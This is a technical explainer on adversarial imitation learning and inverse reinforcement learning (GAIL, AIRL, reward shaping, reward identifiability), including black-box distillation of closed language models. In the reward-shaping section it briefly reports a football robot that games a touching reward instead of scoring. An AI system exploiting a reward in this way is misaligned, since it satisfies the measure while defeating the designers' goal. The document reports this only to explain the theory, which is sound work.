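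A perfect expert never leaves the lane, so D approaches 1 for both actions off the lane, and both have zero cost. The only reason to steer back is the chance to steer on the lane in the next state. Cloning can't learn this from the same demonstrations. GAIL can, but it has to try both actions off the lane and see where they lead. Ho and Ermon say that their method explores at random to find the actions that bring it closer to the expert, whereas DAgger can ask the expert which action to take.

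The costs change as the policy improves. Once the two occupancy measures match, D is 0.5 for every pair and every step has the same cost, −0.69. This final cost couldn't teach a new driver to steer. With a positive λ, the learner stops slightly short of matching the expert and some differences in cost remain, but Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks. GAIL therefore returns a policy but no usable reward. AIRL restructures the discriminator to recover one.

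### Nine control tasks

In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true costs, then gave each learner between 1 and 240 demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. The table shows some of the total rewards for learners trained without an entropy bonus.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
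|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL scored at least 70% in almost every test, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. Behavioural cloning stayed below 60% on Humanoid even with 240 demonstrations. The two feature-based methods did well on the small tasks but scored worse than a random policy on Ant.

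On Reacher, however, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, behavioural cloning beat GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL's average score was below the random policy's −43.2, though GAIL's scores varied widely. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's average to −32.4, still well below cloning's.

The test favoured GAIL because each demonstration held only about every twentieth step of an episode, which made imitation harder. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it is trained on full episodes. Spencer and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their clone matched the expert on HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations.

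GAIL also needed about as many environment steps as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true cost. This was 25 million steps for Hopper and Ant, and 75 million for Humanoid. At 20 decisions a second, 25 million steps would take a real robot about two weeks of continuous operation.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Every episode in the lane example lasts 100 steps. In many tasks, though, an episode can end early, for instance when a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and the sign of the reward then matters. GAIL's reward −log D is always positive, so the learner gains by keeping the episode going, whereas with the alternative log(1 − D), which is always negative, it gains by ending the episode.

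Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much the reward's sign can matter by fixing the discriminator at 0.5 for every pair. This discriminator contains no information about the expert and gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step. On Hopper, where the episode ends when the figure falls, a policy trained on this constant reward reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. Some of GAIL's success on tasks of this kind may therefore come from the reward's sign and not from imitation.

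Their second example shows the opposite failure. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 1/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 1 for the move back to 1. The corresponding rewards, −log D, are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the learner has no incentive to stop taking the detour.

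The remedy is to show the discriminator when an episode has ended. After the last step, the program adds an absorbing state, marked with an extra input, which the learner enters and never leaves. The discriminator compares how much time the expert and the learner spend there, and assigns the state a reward like any other. If the expert finishes quickly, the learner is then rewarded for doing the same.

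Kostrikov and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With the reward −log D and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, but with the absorbing state it learned quickly.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic also reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of about ten on average. GAIL uses each batch of experience once and discards it, whereas Discriminator-Actor-Critic stores all its experience and trains both the policy and the discriminator on old steps as well as new ones. Strictly, this matches a mixture of all past policies to the expert, instead of the current policy. Importance weights could correct for this, but they are hard to estimate, and the method worked well without them.

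### Half a million training runs

By 2021 researchers had proposed many variants of GAIL, but had mostly tested one change at a time. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 of these design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents with random combinations of them. Their ten tasks involved five walking figures and a five-fingered hand, with 11 demonstrations each.

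The study confirmed both of Kostrikov and colleagues' points. Absorbing states were crucial when episodes varied in length, and reusing old experience was necessary to keep the number of environment steps low. The study also found that starting from a cloned policy sped up learning very little in most environments, although Ho and Ermon had expected a considerable gain. The cloned policy usually got worse at once, because its first updates relied on an untrained discriminator and value estimate.

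A discriminator that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the policy's too well makes the policy hard to train. Earlier researchers had therefore considered it essential to restrict the discriminator's gradients. Orsini and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, worked about as well. On the four easiest tasks, the discriminator needed none of these measures, provided it learned slowly enough. Its best learning rate could be more than a hundred times lower than the policy's. Scaling the inputs to a standard range often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement-learning method, and could help or harm depending on the task.

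The source of the demonstrations changed some of the rankings. When the expert was a trained network, the reward log(1 − D) − log D, which AIRL uses, worked best. With human demonstrations, GAIL's −log D did better. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because AIRL's reward corresponds to the reverse KL, which has no upper limit when the learner does something the expert never does, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded. The human demonstrations varied in length but the learner's episodes did not, so an exact match may have been impossible. Comparing only states, not actions, also helped on one of the two human datasets. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason to distrust rankings based only on artificial experts.

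Another weakness is that a discriminator's scores become unreliable far from the demonstrations. To address this, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, train a generative model on the demonstrations. The model scores the learner's state-action pairs, as in GAIL, and proposes an action in each state the learner reaches, as an expert does in DAgger. On six robot tasks, using both signals worked better than using either alone. The proposed actions are not real expert labels, though, since the model was trained only on the demonstrations.

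### What the guarantees depend on

If two occupancy measures are close, the total rewards are close too. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, give the bounds for discounted problems. Let ε_ρ be the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, each scaled to add up to 1. Let ε_BC be the corresponding difference between their action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. For a single learner, the loss in value is at most

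ε_ρ/(1 − γ) and also at most ε_BC/(1 − γ)².

Here 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the error is multiplied by 100 for occupancy matching and by 10,000 for behavioural cloning. Matching occupancy thus avoids the quadratic penalty, as DAgger does when the expert can recover from mistakes. But a small ε_ρ is harder to achieve than a small ε_BC, because the learner needs environment steps to reduce it and has only a sample of the expert's occupancy.

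Because of the second difficulty, adversarial imitation can need more demonstrations than cloning. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares the two when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. With rewards scaled so that no episode earns more than 1, cloning needs on the order of log N_Π/ε demonstrations to bring the gap below ε, where N_Π is the number of candidate policies. The paper's adversarial method needs on the order of σ² log N_R/ε², where N_R is the number of candidate rewards and σ² is the variance of the total reward.

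Gusts of wind in the lane example show why. Suppose gusts push the car out of the lane on 5% of steps in the long run, but on 7% of steps in the few recorded demonstrations. A clone learns to steer in both states regardless of how often each appears. A learner trained to match occupancy, however, will spend less time off the lane than the demonstrations show if it steers like the expert, so the discriminator rewards it for spending more time there.

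The comparison reverses when the reward is simpler than the policy, because N_R is then much smaller than N_Π. With only one candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and requires no demonstrations.

The same paper reduces the number of environment steps by learning the dynamics. After each episode, its algorithm finds the models that fit the observed transitions almost as well as the best one. It then plans with whichever of these models gives the highest predicted reward under the current discriminator. This optimistic choice leads the learner to states where the models' predictions still differ. The paper also constructs hard problems on which, when demonstrations are few, no method can use substantially fewer environment steps than this algorithm.

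The practical version trains neural networks as models. With 64 demonstrations and three random seeds per task, it produced these average rewards:

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | Model-based | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker2d | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

OPT-AIL is an earlier method that explores optimistically without a model. The model made little difference on the first two tasks but a very large difference on Humanoid. GAIL matched its expert on Humanoid in 2016 after 75 million steps, so its low score here may be partly due to a shorter training run.

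Newer theory examines the two penalties in GAIL's objective, one on the cost and one on the policy. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, use a quadratic penalty on the reward and a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference, such as a behavioural clone. With N demonstrations and K episodes of practice, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/K, even for stochastic experts. Earlier bounds for adversarial methods with such experts shrank only as 1/√N and 1/√K. The faster rate applies to the objective with both penalties at fixed strengths. The ordinary imitation gap may shrink more slowly, so the result does not contradict the known lower bounds.

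Matching the expert's occupancy exactly does not determine what the learner does in states the expert never visits. This is harmless for a single learner, which never reaches those states either, but Bergerault and colleagues show that it can be disastrous in games. If another driver could nudge the car out of the lane, the learner's behaviour there would matter, and the demonstrations don't cover it. Their paper describes a two-player game in which the learned policies match the experts' occupancy exactly, yet one player can gain an amount proportional to the horizon by changing its strategy.

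### Imitating closed language models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends on-policy distillation to closed models by using a discriminator in place of the expert's token probabilities. The method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), needs only one expert response y_E for each prompt, collected in advance.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the learner, with an extra output that gives each complete response a score. This score is high for the expert, the reverse of GAIL's D. For a learner's response y to the same prompt, the discriminator minimises

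log(1 + e^(score(y) − score(y_E))),

which is small when the expert's response scores much higher. The learner writes eight responses to each prompt, and a reinforcement-learning step makes those with above-average scores more likely. Then the discriminator trains on the new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive what the ideal discriminator would compute. Apart from a constant for each prompt, its score is

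log(π_E(y|x)/π(y|x)),

where x is the prompt. This is the quantity that ordinary on-policy distillation calculates from the expert's probabilities, here for a whole response instead of a single token. The discriminator estimates from text alone what the closed model does not disclose.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the expert and about 200,000 prompts from real conversations. GPT-4o compared each learner's answers with its own, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. On held-out conversations, a 14-billion-parameter learner scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after cloning and 52.1 after GAD, while the expert scored 51.7. On prompts from other collections, cloning often didn't improve the learner or made it worse, while GAD still helped. In nearly every comparison, human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time.

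These differences are small, and length may explain part of them. The 14-billion-parameter learner's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439 under GAD, while the expert's averaged 329. When Ma and colleagues later repeated the comparison with two learners and three other judging models, GAD's average lead over cloning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

After about 300 steps against a frozen discriminator, the learner was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the expert's. When the discriminator kept training, the learner remained stable for thousands of steps. A discriminator therefore works as a reward only for behaviour close to what it has recently been trained on. The method is also sensitive to the balance between the two models. A 7-billion-parameter learner scored 50.8 with the full method, but 49.0 when the discriminator had no training before adversarial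 training began, slightly below the 49.2 from behavioural cloning.

Continual retraining also has a drawback, because the reward changes after every update. If the learner stops making some mistake for a while, the discriminator may stop penalising it. Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator batch with stored comparisons from earlier in training, but update the learner only on fresh responses. This raised the average scores by a further 1.0 to 2.0 points without extra discriminator training. In the run they examined, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. Orsini and colleagues had already found the same remedy useful in robot control, where the best discriminators trained on as much of the learner's past behaviour as possible.

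Other successors change how the scores are used. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is turning a group of scores into updates for the learner, and it recalibrates the scores within each group. Some methods have the expert grade the learner's responses, which avoids the discriminator but requires a query for every response. *TAD* (2026) applies a learned reward to robot models that act on camera images and instructions, using only recorded runs of the expert. The learner has already trained on different demonstrations, so its behaviour may not resemble the expert's when adversarial training begins.

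## Recovering a reward for changed dynamics with AIRL

GAIL's discriminator ends up scoring every action the same, so it can't serve as a reward for training a new learner. AIRL keeps the adversarial training but also recovers a reward, which Fu and colleagues designed to keep working when the dynamics change. The main obstacle is reward shaping, because a shaped reward and the true reward can produce the same demonstrations.

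### Reward shaping

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often add extra rewards to speed up training, but these can backfire. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football-playing robot that earns a reward for touching the ball as well as for scoring. It vibrates against the ball to collect the touching reward repeatedly and never tries to score.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Without discounting, these terms add up to zero around any loop, so the robot gains nothing by touching the ball repeatedly. With discounting, the terms in an endless episode add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state, and no action can change that. The optimal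 policy therefore stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

Gleave and Toyer extend the result to maximum causal entropy policies. Shaping lowers Q(s,a) and V(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change the probability e^(Q−V) of any action. Doubling the reward does change these probabilities, although the best action stays the same. In the lane example, doubling the reward of ln 99 raises the steering probability from 0.99 to 0.9999.

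Reward shaping helps the designer but creates a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) presents a theorem that goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Under given dynamics, two rewards lead to the same maximum entropy policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term, built from a potential function Φ and averaged over the possible next states, so even unlimited demonstrations from one environment can't determine Φ.

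Suppose the true reward in the lane example is 1 for each step on the lane and 0 for each step off it. Let Φ be 1 on the lane and 0 off it, and assume no discounting.

| Transition | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, steer → on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on, drift → off | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| off, steer → on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| off, drift → off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shaping has turned the true reward, which is for being on the lane, into one that is 1 for steering and 0 for drifting, whichever state the car is in. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour in the original car. If the controls are swapped so that steering leads off the lane, only the true reward still leads to staying on it.

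Shaping remains harmless after the swap if the program recalculates Φ(s') − Φ(s) from the state the car reaches. Steering from the lane would then earn 1 − 1 = 0. Storing the shaped reward as a function of state and action alone causes a problem because it builds the old dynamics into the reward. Steering keeps its bonus for reaching the lane even when it no longer leads there.

### A discriminator with a reward inside it

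GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary classifier whose structure doesn't separate the expert's reward from the learner's current behaviour. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) builds this separation into the discriminator. Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under the expert and q(τ) its probability under the learner. The best possible classifier estimates the probability that τ came from the expert as p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)). The learner's action probabilities are already known, and the dynamics affect p and q equally, so only the expert's side has to be learned.

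For that side, Finn and colleagues used the maximum entropy form e^(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. Since D is high for the learner here, the discriminator becomes

1 − D(τ) = (e^(R(τ))/Z) / (e^(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

Training this classifier also trains the reward. Finn and colleagues proved that the procedure is equivalent to guided cost learning. The gradient for R is the maximum entropy gradient, the best Z is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, and the policy maximises R plus its own entropy. The ideal R stays the same as the learner improves, whereas GAIL's ideal discriminator changes with every policy.

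Fu and colleagues ran the first experiments with this method, which they call GAN-GCL, and found that it learned very poorly. Whole trajectories are too easy to tell apart and produce noisy estimates. In the lane example, a typical episode from an expert who steers 99% of the time has 99 steers and one drift, and is more than 10²⁷ times as likely under the expert as under the coin-tosser. A classifier can separate the two drivers almost perfectly, but its single score for the episode does not show which of the 100 actions were mistakes. The ratios for individual steps are moderate. Steering is about twice as likely under the expert as under the coin-tosser, and drifting is one-fiftieth as likely.

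AIRL therefore classifies single steps:

1 − D(s,a) = e^(f(s,a)) / (e^(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the learner's current probability of the action, which the program fills in. The policy trains on the log odds that the step came from the expert,

log(1 − D(s,a)) − log D(s,a) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

This is f plus a bonus for improbable actions, and the average of that bonus is the policy's entropy, so the learner is doing maximum entropy reinforcement learning with f as its reward.

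Kang points out that the single-step form does not follow strictly from the trajectory form, because an exact classifier for one step would have to account for every time and history that could have led to it. The single-step form is justified because a trajectory's log odds are, up to a constant, a sum of terms f − log π, one for each step. Using each term separately gives the right objective for the policy and a gradient for f of the same form as the maximum causal entropy gradient.

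Training follows the same loop as GAIL, except that the discriminator update changes only f, the policy trains on f − log π, and the program returns the reward along with the policy. Fu and colleagues also include transitions from the previous 20 rounds in each discriminator update, so that the reward keeps penalising mistakes that only earlier policies made. A new learner starting from scratch would repeat those mistakes.

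### Why f becomes the expert's log probability

The best discriminator for a given policy shows what f contains during training. Its odds are the ratio of the two occupancy measures, and solving for f gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)).

The second term rewards states that the expert visits more often than the learner does. When the learner is the coin-tosser and the expert steers 99% of the time, this term is 0.67 on the lane and −3.91 off it. So early in training, f contains a reward for being on the lane.

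As the learner improves, the second term shrinks. Once the two occupancy measures match, it is zero and D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But AIRL's f still contains information, because e^f must now equal π, which equals π_E. The result is

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s),

or −0.01 for steering and −4.6 for drifting in both states. The part that rewarded the lane itself has disappeared.

For a maximum causal entropy expert, log π_E(a|s) equals the soft advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is compared with the state's overall value. The soft advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, since maximising it reproduces the expert's policy. Kang observes that it contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities, which a cloned policy estimates directly.

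The derivation describes the end point of training but does not prove that training reaches it. Gleave and Toyer note that f may never be an exact advantage during training. The expert must also take every action with nonzero probability, because log π_E is minus infinity for an action the expert never takes. The imitation software's guide, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, therefore requires a stochastic expert.

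### Why a portable reward cannot depend on the action

The advantage fails in the car with swapped controls because it rewards the steering action itself. Changing its values would not help, because if the true reward depends only on the state, no reward that distinguishes between actions can be right under all dynamics. To see this, suppose a learned reward r'(s,a) gives two actions a and b different values in some state s.

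1. Choose dynamics under which a and b both lead from s to the same next state.
2. Under the true reward, the two actions are equally good, because they earn the same now and have the same future.
3. Under r', their futures are also the same, so the action with the larger immediate reward is better.
4. The two rewards therefore lead to different policies under these dynamics, and r' is not disentangled for all dynamics.

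Fu and colleagues show this with a three-state example. From a start state, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. Returning to the start gives a reward of 1 from A and −1 from B. Giving these rewards one step earlier, for choosing a or b, leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the dynamics change so that a leads to B, a learner using the early rewards still chooses a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

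The example rules out only rewards that depend on the action, but the AIRL theorem also excludes rewards that depend on the next state. That is too broad, because Gleave and Toyer's version of the shaping theorem shows that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the policy unchanged under all dynamics, provided s' is the state actually reached.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

A reward network that sees only the state cannot represent the advantage, which differs between actions. AIRL solves this by splitting f into two learned functions of the state:

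f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is meant to represent the reward, while h accounts for the shaping. The discriminator and the policy use all of f during training, but g is the part to reuse in a new environment.

This split recovers the true reward r under the assumptions that r depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and training reaches its ideal end point. The proof compares two expressions for the same advantage.

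1. With deterministic dynamics, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).
2. Since f equals the advantage, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) for every possible transition.
3. Rearranging gives [g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')].
4. The left side depends only on s, so the right side must be the same for every state that can follow s.
5. If enough states share predecessors, this forces V − h to be the same constant everywhere. Then g equals r plus a constant, and h equals V plus a constant.

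Step 5 requires the decomposability condition. Two states are linked if a single state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The condition holds if every pair of states is linked. The lane example satisfies it because the car can go from the lane to either state.

Gleave and Toyer show how easily the condition can fail. On a chequered grid where the learner must move to a neighbouring square at every step, each move changes the colour it stands on. No square leads to both colours, so the two colours are never linked. The learned reward can then include a penalty of c on white squares and a bonus of γc on black ones. This makes no difference while the learner has to alternate between colours. But if new dynamics allow it to stay still, it may settle on a black square merely to collect the bonus. Allowing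 the expert to stay still during the demonstrations would fix the problem by linking the colours.

Fu and colleagues say that all their test environments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds in standard simulated control tasks or Atari games.

Random dynamics cause a different problem. The advantage of steering from the lane is one number, but if a gust sometimes blows the car off, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) takes one value when the car stays on and another when it does not. Fu and colleagues interpret each value as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the split as only approximate in such environments.

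### The car with swapped controls

In the lane example with no discounting, g is −0.01 on the lane and −4.6 off it, and h is 4.6 higher on the lane than off it. Drifting off the lane gives −0.01 − 4.6, or about −4.6, as required. Steering back gives −4.6 + 4.6, which comes to −0.01 with unrounded values. The difference in g between the two states is ln 99, so AIRL finds from environment steps the same lane reward that MaxEnt IRL found with a model of the dynamics.

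After the controls are swapped, the car can keep the expert's old policy or use a new one trained on either form of the reward. The results in the table count the states that the actions lead to, and new training uses the same entropy bonus as before.

| What the car keeps | New behaviour | Time on the lane |
|---|---|---|
| The old policy | Steers 99% of the time | 1% |
| The state-action reward, −0.01 for steering and −4.6 for drifting | Steers 99% of the time | 1% |
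| The state-only reward, −0.01 on the lane and −4.6 off it | Drifts 99% of the time | 99% |

Retraining on the state-action reward reproduces the old policy exactly, despite the extra environment steps. With the state-only reward, the learner discovers that drifting now leads to the lane.

This success relies on the expert's reward depending on states rather than actions. Another driver might be indifferent to the lane but enjoy steering, with a reward of ln 99 for each steer. This driver would produce the same demonstrations, so AIRL would return the same g. In the rewired car, the learner would stay on the lane while this driver would steer off it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that demonstrations from sufficiently different dynamics can reveal the difference.

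Economists often remove the same ambiguity by assuming instead that the reward of one action is known in every state. Kang explains this with a model of bus maintenance in which the cost of replacing an engine is known. In the lane example, setting the reward for drifting to zero in both states would give a reward of 4.6 for steering in both, which is right for the driver who enjoys steering but not for the one who wants to stay in the lane. Either approach can find the true reward only if its assumption fits the expert.

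### Random problems, a maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, while the state-action version recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new random transitions and trained new policies on each recovered reward. Policies trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, but those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

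The next experiments used two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, where the way round the wall was on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Each method learned from the original environment. Those that recovered a reward then used it to train a new policy in the changed environment, while GAIL's policy was run there without retraining. The table shows average scores over five runs.

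| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL came close to the score of a policy trained on the true reward. Policies from the other methods kept taking the old path, which was now blocked. On the ant task, state-only AIRL was the only imitation method that got the ant to move forward. The ant learned to turn its body and crawl with its two hind legs, a gait that none of the demonstrations contained, but its score was only 41% of that of an ant trained on the true reward.

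The comparison with GAIL is uneven, because GAIL's policy was not trained with the disabled legs. But state-action AIRL was trained in the changed environments and still failed, so extra training alone does not explain the result. GAN-GCL failed even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states is not enough either. The method must also learn well in the original environment, which GAN-GCL did not.

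The form of g may also have helped. In the control tasks, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a two-layer neural network for h. A linear reward can express a general preference for moving forwards but can fit few details of the expert's gait. These experiments do not show how well a more flexible g would transfer.

### Performance without a change of dynamics

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on imitation alone, with 50 demonstrations per task and an unchanged environment. The table again gives averages over five runs.

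| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

State-action AIRL did about as well as GAIL, scoring higher on two tasks and lower on the other two. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence against Ho and Ermon's view that learning a reward is indirect and inefficient. However, this is the version of AIRL whose reward failed to transfer.

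The state-only version scored lower than the state-action version on all four tasks. The difference was small on Swimmer but large on HalfCheetah, where the state-only score was less than half the expert's. If the random policy's score is set to 0% and the expert's to 100%, the state-only version scored about 67% on HalfCheetah, compared with 94% for GAIL. One possible reason is that the usual rewards for these tasks include a small penalty for large actions, which a reward that depends only on the state cannot express.

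The state-only version also requires the state that followed each action. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) considers this infeasible in many settings where the learner has only recorded data or sees only part of the state, and no faithful simulator exists. It therefore uses the state-action form instead of the state-only one, which Fu and colleagues designed for transfer.

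## Testing whether a recovered reward transfers

AIRL's success in the lane example depends on assuming that the reward is a function of state alone, which demonstrations from the original car cannot confirm. Before testing a recovered reward, it helps to know how much of it the expert's behaviour could have determined.

### What one environment leaves open

Unlimited demonstrations from one environment cannot reveal the shaping term, even if the expert is soft-optimal, meaning that it maximises its total reward plus its own entropy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom this leaves. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward fits the expert's policy:

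r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

The chosen v is the expert's value function under that reward. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The lane example has four state-action pairs, so the reward has four numbers. The two action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only two independent constraints and leaves two free numbers, one per state.

One of them is a constant added to every reward, which changes no decision in an episode of fixed length. The other is how the driver's reward is divided between being on the lane and steering. Let k be the reward for each step on the lane and 4.6 − k the reward for each act of steering. As before, there is no discounting, and the lane reward depends on the state each action leads to. In the ordinary car, steering earns both rewards and drifting earns neither. Steering therefore earns 4.6 more than drifting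 for every k, so the driver steers 99% of the time whatever the value of k.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the expert's behaviour does not determine rewards for state-action pairs the expert has no chance of visiting. Those rewards matter if new dynamics make the pairs reachable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) therefore judges a data source by how the reward will be used. In the car example, the value of k matters only when the controls are swapped.

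### How a second environment settles the reward

The same driver now demonstrates in the car with swapped controls. Steering earns 4.6 − k as before, but drifting now leads to the lane and earns k. The log odds of steering are therefore 4.6 − 2k.

| k | What the driver wants | Steers in the ordinary car | Steers in the rewired car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | To steer | 99% | 99% |
| 2.3 | Both equally | 99% | 50% |
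| 4.6 | To be on the lane | 99% | 1% |

The steering rate in the second car gives k directly. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that two soft-optimal experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the two experts don't determine the reward if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong one.

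*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a program can check. For each action a, let T¹_a and T²_a be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Place I − γ₁T¹_a beside I − γ₂T²_a, and stack the results for all actions. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For the two cars, with any shared discount factor between 0 and 1, the matrix has four rows and rank 3, so they meet the condition.

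Two drivers of the same car can also be enough if one is less patient. The benefit of being on the lane arrives one step after the action, so an impatient driver who wants to be on the lane steers less often than a patient one. A driver who only enjoys steering gets the benefit immediately, so impatience doesn't change how often they steer.

Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards cannot be recovered, however many experts are observed, when the problem has an exogenous variable. Neither the actions nor the other variables influence such a variable. A driver may love sunny days, for example, but no action changes the weather, so this preference never affects the driving. Failing to recover it also does no harm in a new environment where the weather is equally beyond control, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate, weaker condition for a reward that only has to work in one particular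 new environment.

### How different the environments must be

Real demonstrations only provide estimates, so a pair of environments can meet the rank condition and still require many demonstrations to tell two rewards apart. Suppose the second environment is a wet road, where steering reaches the lane 90% of the time and drifting always leads off it. This pair also meets the rank condition. The log odds of steering are 4.6 − 0.1k, so a driver who only wants to steer does so 99.0% of the time, and a driver who only wants to be in the lane steers 98.4% of the time. Telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 1,500 recorded actions, compared with a handful in the rewired car.

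*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which two environments pass the rank test but a reward recovered from them transfers badly. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and a very small effect in the second. Both experts are nearly optimal for the exact negative of the true reward. A policy trained on that negated reward does badly in a third environment where actions matter.

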